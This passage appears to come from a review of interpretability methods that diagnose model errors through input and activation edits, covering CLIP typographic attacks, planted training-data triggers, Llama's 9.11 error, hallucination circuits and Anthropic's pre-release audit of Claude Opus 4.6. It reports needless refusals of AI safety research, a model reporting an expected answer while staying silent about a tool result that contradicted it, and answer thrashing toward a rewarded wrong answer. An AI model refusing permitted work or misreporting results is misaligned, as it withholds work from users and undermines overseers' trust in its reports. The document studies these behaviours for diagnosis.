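To measure how often such edits work, Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs, changing 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. They counted an edit as a success if it changed the top label to the predicted class. The table gives four of the results.

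| Word added | Predicted class | How they found the word | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | From a neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By trying out class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a neuron | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | From a neuron | 36.4% |

The researchers found "shark" without looking inside the model, and it worked better than two of the three words they had found by examining neurons. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron is involved, because CLIP's ability to read text predicts the same errors. A prediction that depends on the neuron would be a better test. For example, the neuron for waste containers also responds to necklaces. If pasting a picture of a necklace into an image pushed the label towards "waste container", CLIP's ability to read could not explain the change.

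Goh and colleagues edited activations in another part of the study, on emotions. They ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron that seemed to contribute most to an emotion word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but not how much of the effect of "$$$" on a photograph of a dog passes through the finance neuron.

It is also debatable whether CLIP mistakes one thing for another in these errors. Given a photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" printed all over it, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 percent. That is wrong for someone who wants the animal's breed, but the photograph does contain the word "pizza", and the classifier has to put one label first. CLIP may still represent both the dog and the writing.

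Later work has used better controls. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a test set called SCAM from photographs of real objects with misleading written labels. Each photograph also has a version with the label removed and a version with digitally added text. Comparing the original with the label-free version isolates the effect of the label in an otherwise similar scene, and the digital version shows whether digital text is a fair substitute for a real label.

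*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) looks inside the model for the parts that read text. The study added words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs, because a fixed position makes it easier to see which attention components respond to the words. It then assembled a circuit, a set of components that together process the text, using photographs with a random wrong class name at a random position.

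### An automated search for patches

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) introduced SNAFUE, a method meant to find errors like the baseball one on a large scale. It needs a person only to describe the results. In one example, they used it to look for objects that make a classifier label photocopiers as printers.

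SNAFUE first generates artificial patches that make the classifier label photocopiers as printers. An artificial patch that looks like a cat may work because of a hidden pattern unrelated to cats, so SNAFUE then looks for ordinary pictures with the same effect. It runs the artificial patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through the classifier and selects the 300 pictures whose late-layer activations are most similar to those of the patches. It leaves out pictures for which "printer" is already among the classifier's ten most likely labels. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of photocopiers and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in "printer". Many of those ten were pictures of cats.

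The internal analysis thus predicts that pictures with similar activations will have similar effects on the label. The researchers tested this on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, with ten pictures for each pair. Of these 50,000 pictures, 3,451 (6.9 percent) changed the label to the target class in at least half of the photographs. The ten pictures were the best of 300 candidates for each pair, so the rate for all candidates would almost certainly be lower. The researchers also appear to have chosen and scored the pictures on the same 50 photographs, which would make the results somewhat better than on new photographs.

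As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. Only 10.4 percent of these patches changed the label at least half the time, which makes the 6.9 percent success rate less disappointing. The researchers would also have needed to screen 300 randomly chosen pictures to measure how much the similar activations contributed.

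The method mostly failed when the classes were unrelated. The researchers looked for pictures that would make the classifier mistake items of clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. Only one of 1,000 pictures worked on at least half of the photographs, though more than half worked on at least one. A single successful example is therefore weak evidence that an error is general.

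SNAFUE also found pictures that worked for all nine earlier copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including three from the atlas study. These tests used ResNet18 rather than InceptionV1, and in most cases the objects were similar to the original ones. As with the blue water, this suggests that the errors come from the training data or from how such networks learn in general.

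Even a successful set of pictures may not reveal the cause. For one pair of dog breeds, redbone and vizsla, the selected pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. To find out, they would have needed further edits that changed one property at a time.

### Explanations that leave the picture alone

Two other methods from the same period explain errors without pasting anything into a photograph. One is Barlow, a tool that Singla, Nushi and colleagues presented in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021). It groups photographs by features taken from a separate network, then looks for groups in which the classifier makes unusually many errors. For example, if a classifier made more errors than usual on photographs of monasteries surrounded by greenery, Barlow could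 report the increase and link it to a feature for greenery.

Such an increase comes from comparing existing photographs, without editing the pictures or the classifier's activations. In this example, greenery might cause the increase, or it might tend to occur with something else that does, such as an unusual viewpoint. Adding or removing plants in photographs of monasteries would help distinguish these possibilities.

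Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, edited the activation. They used example pictures to learn a direction for each concept on a list. For a misclassified photograph, they added or subtracted these directions until the classifier gave the correct label, and the concepts that needed the largest changes formed the explanation. As with other directions selected for their effect, a change that corrects the label need not reverse the cause of the error. They therefore trained models with planted spurious correlations, so that they knew the right explanation in advance. The method identified the planted correlation from a single misclassified photograph.

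Planted causes also help in judging what a success rate means. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 causes in an ImageNet classifier by tampering with a small share of its training photographs. For one, they relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". After training, the classifier labelled images with a fork "cicada" only 30.8 percent of the time. The rates for their other three everyday objects were between 37 and 43 percent, while artificial triggers such as a pasted smiley usually worked more than 90 percent of the time.

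The fork diagnosis is true by construction, yet the corresponding edit fails more than two times out of three, so a modest success rate doesn't rule out a correct diagnosis. The atlas patches succeeded about two times in five, roughly as often as these planted everyday objects, although the networks and procedures differ too much for an exact comparison.

The same experiment tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a photograph that seem to matter most for the label. Even when a planted patch was plainly visible, most of the tools struggled to mark it more accurately than a simple edge detector did. Methods that generate new pictures to trigger an error were more useful for finding the planted causes, though they also needed much improvement.

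### Gradual edits and changes the editor adds

Pasting works for objects, but not for properties such as the colour of an animal's fur. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) change such properties with an image-editing model that follows written instructions. By adjusting how closely the model follows the instruction, they can darken a dog's fur in small steps and record the classifier's output at each one.

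Penzel and Denzler's score is roughly the average size of the change in output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point at each step. Intermediate steps can reveal effects that a comparison of the two endpoints misses. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a person is old as 0.2 with brown hair, 0.6 with grey hair and 0.2 with white hair, because bleached hair is fashionable among young people. The total effect of changing brown to white is zero, but each step changes the output by 0.4. Since random fluctuations can also produce a high score, they compare it with the scores from 10,000 random orderings of the steps.

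Tests of the method used three classifiers trained to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-furred dog made both biased classifiers switch to whichever animal was dark in their training data, while the ordinary one kept answering "dog". Darkening the background as a control changed none of the answers.

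The scores for this photograph differed little between the biased classifiers (0.0109 and 0.0110) and the ordinary one (0.0099), and all three were statistically significant. The effects of the background edit were also significant, although at least ten times smaller. A significant score therefore does not show that a property matters enough to cause an error. The difference between the biased and ordinary classifiers was clearer across all the test photographs of dark-furred cats, where the biased ones averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the ordinary one averaged 0.0015.

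They also report that their score predicts better than highlighting tools whether an edit will change the label. For the two biased classifiers, it was right 84 and 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 68 percent for the highlighting tools. But the comparison gives their score an advantage, because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs during the same edit whose result it is supposed to predict.

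The ordinary classifier may have responded to fur colour because colour gives it some real information, or it may have responded to something else that the editing model changed. Editing models learn from pictures in which properties occur together, so an instruction to make someone's hair grey might also add a few wrinkles. An age classifier could then respond to the wrinkles, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the response to the hair. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limitation and give examples of failed edits. They point out that users can inspect the edited pictures to check that only the intended property has changed.

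People can spot wrinkles by looking at the edited pictures, but they may miss subtler changes. Casper and colleagues note that changes people can barely see are often enough to make a classifier fail. The background edit is a partial safeguard, because any traces the editing model leaves in every picture should also affect the result of that edit. It would not reveal unwanted changes that come only with darker fur, such as differently shaped ears.

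Comparing several classifiers on the same edited pictures is a better safeguard. All three received the same unwanted changes from the editing model, but only the two biased ones changed their answers, so the unwanted changes are unlikely to explain the difference. This comparison is rarely possible, because someone investigating a deployed classifier usually has no unbiased version of it.

Two of Penzel and Denzler's other experiments do not use the editing model. In one, they studied classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Many photographs of harmless moles in a public archive show colourful patches beside the mole, and a classifier can learn to rely on these patches. They cut out such patches and blended them into photographs of melanomas, gradually making the patches less transparent. Four classifiers trained on biased data scored between 0.0021 and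 0.0053, while those trained without patches scored at most 0.0006. One biased classifier, a ResNet18, on average changed its answer from melanoma to harmless mole.

The other experiment used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. CLIP matched each toy with its correct description best when the toy was seen from the side, and worst from the front or back. A turntable changes the viewing angle without software having to generate the new image, but it can't change other features, such as whether a dog's fur is light or dark.

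None of these edits requires access to the classifier's activations. Researchers must name the property before they can test it with this method, and Penzel and Denzler suggest combining it with tools that search a network for features. Researchers could then use an atlas or an SAE to find a candidate property, such as fur colour, and edit it gradually to measure its effect on the label.

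## Language models: two errors explained as one thing mistaken for another

Two well-known diagnoses of language models resemble the baseball example, in which a classifier seemed to take one thing for another. The first is that a model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because it treated the numbers as Bible verses or dates. The second is that a model invents facts about a person because it mistakes recognising the name for knowing the answer. The evidence for these two diagnoses comes mainly from activation edits, whereas the image studies mostly tested theirs by editing pictures. Some of the most useful input edits are missing for the language models.

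### 9.11 and 9.8 as Bible verses or dates

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released Monitor (Meng, Huang and colleagues), a tool for viewing and editing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Monitor groups the neurons that are active on a prompt by concept and flags groups that seem out of place. One demonstration used the question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, which Llama tended to get wrong. The main suspected causes were neurons connected with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Reading the numbers as dates or verses could explain the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 11 comes after verse 8.

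*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that the error rate fell by 21 percent when the Transluce team turned these neurons down. It gives neither the starting rate nor the number of comparisons. If Llama had been wrong half the time, most of its errors would have remained, with the rate falling to 29 percent if the figure means percentage points or to about 40 percent if it means a relative reduction.

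The result is evidence that the neurons contribute to the wrong answer. It doesn't show that Llama mistook the numbers for verses, because a neuron that responds to "9:11" in scripture might respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them. To attribute the improvement to verses and dates in particular, researchers would also have to compare it with the effect of turning down the same number of neurons for unrelated concepts.

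A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's founding announcement, used Monitor on a similar error. Llama answered "zero" when asked how many "rs" are in "berry", and neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two. This is a single prompt, but the diagnosis is easy to check. If it is right, asking about "the letter r" instead of "rs" should correct the answer without any activation edit.

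### The same error traced to the prompt's format

Sandoval studied the chat version of the same Llama model and found that its answer depended on the text around the question. The model wrongly chose 9.11 when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, but chose 9.8 when it had only "Answer:" after it. The model also usually made the error in Meta's official chat format.

To find where the format had its effect, Sandoval copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. Copying the whole activation at a layer made the model produce strings of slashes and other nonsense. Copying only the attention module's output corrected the answer in layer 10 of 32, but not in layer 9 or 11. Copying in the opposite direction made the working prompt fail. In the chain X → Z → Y, the format (X) changes attention in layer 10 (Z), which changes the answer (Y). This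 is a better test than turning neurons down because it uses values that Z has on a real prompt and changes Z in both directions.

Sandoval also claims, more surprisingly, that the even-numbered attention heads do the comparing. Copying any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads reportedly corrected the answer every time. Seven were never enough, and copying odd-numbered heads never worked. But the numbering is arbitrary, since reordering the heads along with their weights wouldn't change the model's output, so there is no obvious reason for the even-numbered heads to share a function.

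The evidence is also much weaker than the reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials suggest. The model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time. The 1,000 trials therefore amount to one observation. An appendix on other models lists error rates such as 85 and 95 percent from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10 percent.

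Sandoval tried the repair on five pairs of numbers, but only two of them produced the error in the failing format. The repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 and failed on 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval describes it as successful on four pairs, which includes the three that the model had answered correctly without it.

The paper has other inconsistencies. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads, which contradicts the claim about eight. An appendix lists the failing "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, so it is unclear which prompts the experiments on individual neurons compared. Sandoval also reports trying every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each, in a total of at most five hours. That is 2 × (2¹⁶ − 1) × 50, or about 6.6 million runs, so the model would have had to complete more than 360 runs per second, one at a time.

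Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight heads does not work either. Sandoval claims that a correct comparison needs five SAE features, that each even head contributes to two or three of them, and that eight heads always supply all five while seven do not. If one contributing head is enough to activate a feature, and every set of eight heads supplies that feature, then at most seven heads do not contribute to it. A set of seven can lack the feature only if it consists of exactly those heads. At most five of the 11,440 sets of seven could therefore fail, one per feature, but Sandoval reports that all 11,440 did.

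The effect of format and the result of copying layer 10 are plausible for this one question, but the claim about even heads needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a different account of how a language model compares two numbers. A single head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second, and 12 neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the two. When the researchers froze those neurons, editing the model's representation of the numbers affected its answers significantly less.

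### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

The two diagnoses could both be right, because one concerns what in the prompt triggers the error and the other concerns what the model represents while making it. For example, the "Q:" and "A:" labels might make the verse neurons more active, and attention in layer 10 might pass on their influence. Sandoval used Monitor to find neurons that were active on "9.11" and compared ten of them across formats. Most differed only slightly. One, for example, went from 0.12 in the working format to 0.18 in the chat format. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, since small differences could add up across many neurons. A direct test would lower the verse neurons' activations on the failing prompt to their values on the working prompt and check whether the error stops.

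*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, offers a third explanation, which doesn't depend on verses or formats. It attributes the error to the way models split numbers into tokens. Since 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", a model that compares its final token with that of 9.8 will find 11 larger than 8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces a response in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, states that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation, but the mistake described in this response is simpler than confusing decimals with Bible verses.

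The way models represent numbers may also contribute. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers that differed in one digit. How close the two numbers were had little effect on its errors, which suggests that it represents numbers by their digits rather than by their size. Sandoval cites this as a possible cause of the 9.11 error. But comparing digit by digit would give the right answer, because the first decimal digit is 8 in one number and 1 in the other. To make the error, the model must also treat "11" as a unit.

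The table shows what each explanation predicts, in its simplest form, if researchers change the failing "Q:" and "A:" prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Verses or dates | Prompt format | Decimals read as whole numbers | Sandoval's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put only "Answer:" after the question | Error stays | Error stops | Error stays | Error stopped |
| Ask about 8.7 and 8.12 | Error stays | Error stays | Error stays | Error stopped |
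| Add "metres" after each number | Error stops | Error stays | Error stays | None |
| Write 9.8 as 9.80 | Unclear | Error stays | Error stops | None |

The first result favours the format explanation, but none of the three explanations predicts the second. Llama compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in the format that was supposed to make it fail, even though August 12 comes after August 7 and 12 is larger than 7. A date explanation limited to September 11 would fit this result but not the error on 10.9 and 10.11. Both failing pairs include a number ending in ".11", which could easily be a coincidence among five pairs.

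The order of the numbers is another possible cause, since 9.11 came second in Sandoval's question. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second of two numbers, whatever their values. Sandoval reports no test with the order reversed. Qwen2.5-7B made its mistake when 9.11 came first, so order can't explain that model's error.

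All of these models are now old. In the same study, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were at most 70 percent accurate on a harder task, comparing numbers in different notations, when given one example. GPT-4.1, which is also no longer current, was over 92 percent accurate.

### A familiar name mistaken for a known answer

The second diagnosis comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They started with a name Claude didn't know, Michael Batkin. When they asked Claude to name Batkin's sport in one word, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport, outside the chat format, it filled in "pickleball".

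In an attribution graph of the apology, features for sport pushed Claude to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it to apologise. The "can't answer" features received direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, so the researchers concluded that Claude refuses by default in a chat. "Unknown name" features strengthened the refusal, and they too seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared.

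When Claude was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "basketball". On this account, Claude answers a question about a person when recognising the name switches off the default refusal.

On this account, Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, as discussed earlier, because recognising his name made this circuit misfire. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while the "known answer" features were inactive for Batson.

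The researchers then edited the features.

| Question | Activation edit | Claude's response |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Turn up "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Turn down "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Turn up "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Turn up "known answer" | Invents an answer |
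| A paper by Karpathy | Turn down "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

This explanation has been tested more completely than either diagnosis of the 9.11 error. Changing the name from Karpathy to Batson stopped the false citation and changed the features. Turning the features down on the Karpathy question also stopped the false citation, and turning them up on the Batson question produced a false answer. The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the edits, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

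The main weakness is the size of the edits. Lindsey and colleagues report that they needed quite high strengths compared with the features' natural activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The features were only weakly active on the Karpathy question. As with the "violence" feature, such large edits don't show that the features' natural activity was enough to change the answer. Researchers could test this by setting the features on the Batson question to the exact values they had on the Karpathy question, then counting false citations over many responses.

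The comparison of names is also rather loose, because Karpathy and Batson differ in more than familiarity. Claude could draw on Karpathy's work in deep learning, for instance, to make a plausible guess. Asking for a paper by a famous athlete would help separate the effect of recognising a name from the effect of knowing about the person's research. If recognising a name is enough to suppress the refusal, Claude should invent a title for the athlete too. If it declines to name a paper, the "known answer" features must depend on the question as well as the name.

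### How often attribution graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and note that this is difficult to quantify. On the other three quarters, the method failed to find an explanation, rather than finding one that turned out to be false, so the figure does not measure how many diagnoses survive testing.

The published cases all come from the successful quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. Even in these cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their editing technique also guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and edits. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's response. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues,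 a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since published replications and extensions of the method.

### Known and unknown names in other models

Similar features exist in other models. A few months before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for SAE features that separate known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They later repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

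Some of their examples are small input edits. A feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". These edits are better evidence that an unfamiliar name activates the second feature than a comparison of two different people is.

To test the link from feature to refusal, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects and added one feature at a time to its activations, with ten random features as a control. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer write to that feature's direction in its activations greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although the diagnosis of Claude's false citation depends on this effect. The effects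 were weaker overall in the two larger models.

These edits were also large, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation. Adding the "unknown" feature at a name made later heads, including those that normally retrieve facts about the subject, attend less to that name. The feature may therefore affect what the model can recall as well as whether it tries to answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up covering languages beyond English, found such features spread over layers 4 to 10, whereas the original study found the clearest separation around layer 9.

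### Models that do not refuse by default

Default refusal seems to vary much more between models than name recognition does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 62.9 percent and a Qwen3 model 1.7 percent of PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. If a model almost never refuses, suppressed refusals can't explain most of its errors.

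*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found an extreme case in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measures of activation concentration separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models refused twice and hedged once. Recognising a famous name did not make a model's answers reliable either. Under strict grading, the largest model was fully correct about 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest was not fully correct about any of them.

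A study of ten models from five families suggests a different sequence from the one in Claude. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the balance between answering and abstaining just before a response begins:

Δ = (score of the likeliest token that starts an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention such as "I don't know")

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched the full response in 97.6 percent of cases. On unanswerable questions, Δ was positive or zero 27 percent of the time. Support for answering built up through about the first 80 percent of the layers, whether or not the model finally abstained. The components that favour abstaining had much effect only in the later layers, and they were often too weak to change the outcome.

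In Claude, by contrast, refusal seems to be on from the start until something suppresses it. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because "can't answer" features could be active early without yet favouring particular words, and unanswerable questions differ from questions about obscure people. Running the same measurements on both kinds of question in one model would show whether the order really differs.

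Nguyen and colleagues also edited activations. Multiplying the output of the abstention components by up to three reduced unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Removing the components labelled as promoting answers unexpectedly made the models answer more often, with more changes from abstaining to answering (31.7 percent) than the reverse (3.4 percent). They conclude that these components also help models to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the label describes only part of what the components do.

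### Errors that resemble recall

An association with the name could instead explain the false citation. Karpathy is known for deep learning, and Claude named a famous deep learning paper. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined errors of this kind in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. They blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. In Llama, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this standard.

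Associated errors made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of those about the least popular. Models also produced them through the same internal steps as correct answers. Models trained to refuse instead of making errors learned to refuse on 82 percent of the unassociated errors but only 33 percent of the associated ones. This suggests that a model may fail to refuse because recalling a false association looks much like recalling a fact, whether or not a recognition feature has suppressed anything.

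Models carry some information about whether they know a particular fact. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found directions in activations that distinguish facts a model will recall correctly from those it will get wrong. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe on Llama's activations predicted failures on PopQA better than the text of the question did, and most of this advantage remained after the researchers excluded refusals. But these signals work less well on associated errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, existing detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 at separating Llama's associated errors from its correct answers, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors.

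*H-Neurons* (2025) suggests instead that neurons associated with invented facts reflect a general tendency to comply. The researchers found neurons whose activity predicts false answers, altered them, and tested whether models went along with false premises, misleading documents, sceptical users and harmful instructions. Changing a feature specific to known names should have little effect on how a model responds to harmful requests that mention no one, so the same edits could help distinguish this explanation from the one for Claude.

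Results from more recent commercial models suggest that fame alone does not cause these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. In one Claude setting, the error rate fell from 34.2 to 17.4 percent. The study attributes the errors to learned links between particular people and attributes, such as institutions or awards, which is close to the association account of the Karpathy error. It does not rule out the misfire, because models generally know more about famous people, and this could hide any harm that recognition does. To isolate that harm, researchers would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar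 names only on questions whose answers the model does not know.

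## Diagnoses from pre-release audits and incident investigations

Developers also have to explain misbehaviour they did not set out to study, found in a pre-release audit or a real incident. They can search the model's training data, which outsiders usually can't, but they often have only a few transcripts and little time. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and later investigated several break-ins by Claude models.

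### An English message answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one example, a distressed user wrote in English that it was 3 a.m., their mother was asleep in the next room and they were drinking vodka. The model replied in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", it still replied in Russian.

Anthropic's diagnosis was that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The internal evidence for this began earlier in the message than the word "vodka", which counts against the most obvious explanation, that "vodka" triggered the switch. The system card for Opus 4.6, an account of the model's pre-release tests, reports that an SAE feature for Russia became active on "next", several words before "vodka". On "sitting", also before "vodka", a tool that puts activations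 into words described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. The model processes text from left to right, so "vodka" could not have affected its activations at either word. Anthropic called the tool an activation oracle, but it wrote free-form descriptions and seems to have been an early NLA, so its agreement with the later NLA is not independent evidence.

If the diagnosis is right, changing "vodka" should make little difference, so the champagne edit is closer to a control than to a test of the supposed cause. Researchers could test the cause by rewriting the message in fluent, idiomatic English, or by adding that the user grew up in Ohio, and counting the Russian replies over many samples. They could also turn down the Russia feature while the model reads the original message, to see whether the switch to Russian depends on it.

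The team looked for the same pattern in five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the NLA's descriptions for language names. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random. But the model switched languages in all five cases, so these transcripts can't show whether the NLA would also have named a foreign language on similar prompts that the model answered in English.

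The team later found faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. These examples slightly change the meaning of the diagnosis. If awkward English often came with a Russian reply in training, the model had learned a real pattern in its data, much as the image classifier may have learned that noodles go with woks.

### Misreported results, memorised answers and needless refusals

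The auditors also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a surprising result from a software tool and reported the result it expected. In one test, a user asked an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a tool that runs code. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

Features related to bugs and deception were active in this transcript, so Anthropic investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, an "ends in 91" feature from the question outcompeted an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

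The timing of the deception features fits this explanation. They became active after the model had written 491, so they can't have caused that answer, and the NLA's references to deception began only at the answer. The auditors concluded that the model registered the discrepancy after the fact. This inference is sound only if their tools would have detected an earlier intention to deceive. A simple input edit to test the explanation would be to ask for a calculation too long for the model to finish before it calls the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should then report whatever the tool returns.

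During training, Opus 4.6 would also work out one answer to a problem and repeatedly write a different one, a behaviour Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". On a geometry problem, the model kept calculating an area of 24 and writing 48. It wrote that it was typing 48 by accident, attributed this to a demon, and finally submitted 48.

The auditors already suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers, and training had mistakenly given a higher reward for 48 on this problem. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, and 48 was described as the standard answer in a description of the model's activations at that stage. The training record strengthens this diagnosis because it doesn't depend on either tool. Anthropic also reports that thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels. Changing the triangle's dimensions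 would test the diagnosis directly, since a memorised 48 should have much less influence on a problem the model has not seen.

A feature for panic and anxiety was also active during thrashing. But it was active in many long stretches of reasoning without apparent distress, so it does little to explain the thrashing.

The audit also found a real case like the refused Python question. Researchers had complained that Claude models refused reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent of a set of such requests, down from around 60 percent for the previous generation. In one refused request, a user wanted help making test prompts more realistic so that a model couldn't recognise them as tests. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour became active at about that part of the request, and Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken legitimate research for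 something harmful. The features were active before the refusal began, so they could have caused it, but this timing doesn't show that they did.

### How far to trust an NLA's description

Several of these diagnoses rely on NLA descriptions, which often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the model had read. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during the NLA's training, even though the descriptions became more informative.

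True claims recurred at several nearby tokens more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

These checks apply only to claims about the text. A diagnosis usually depends on a claim about what the model is computing, such as that it represents the user as a Russian speaker, and nobody can check that against the text. The team also acknowledges that an NLA, which is itself a language model, could infer things that the activation does not encode. If an activation encodes only awkward English and a drink at 3 a.m., an NLA might still infer "Russian". The SAE feature for Russia is useful here because an SAE does a much simpler calculation and is less able to add such inferences.

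To test whether a description captures something that affects the model's output, the researchers edited descriptions and turned them back into activations. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break before it already mentioned a rabbit.

They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then rebuilt an activation from each version. Subtracting the original version from the edited one gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's activation h at the line break:

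h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Entirely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be spread over other layers or tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the activation at the line break normally contributes.

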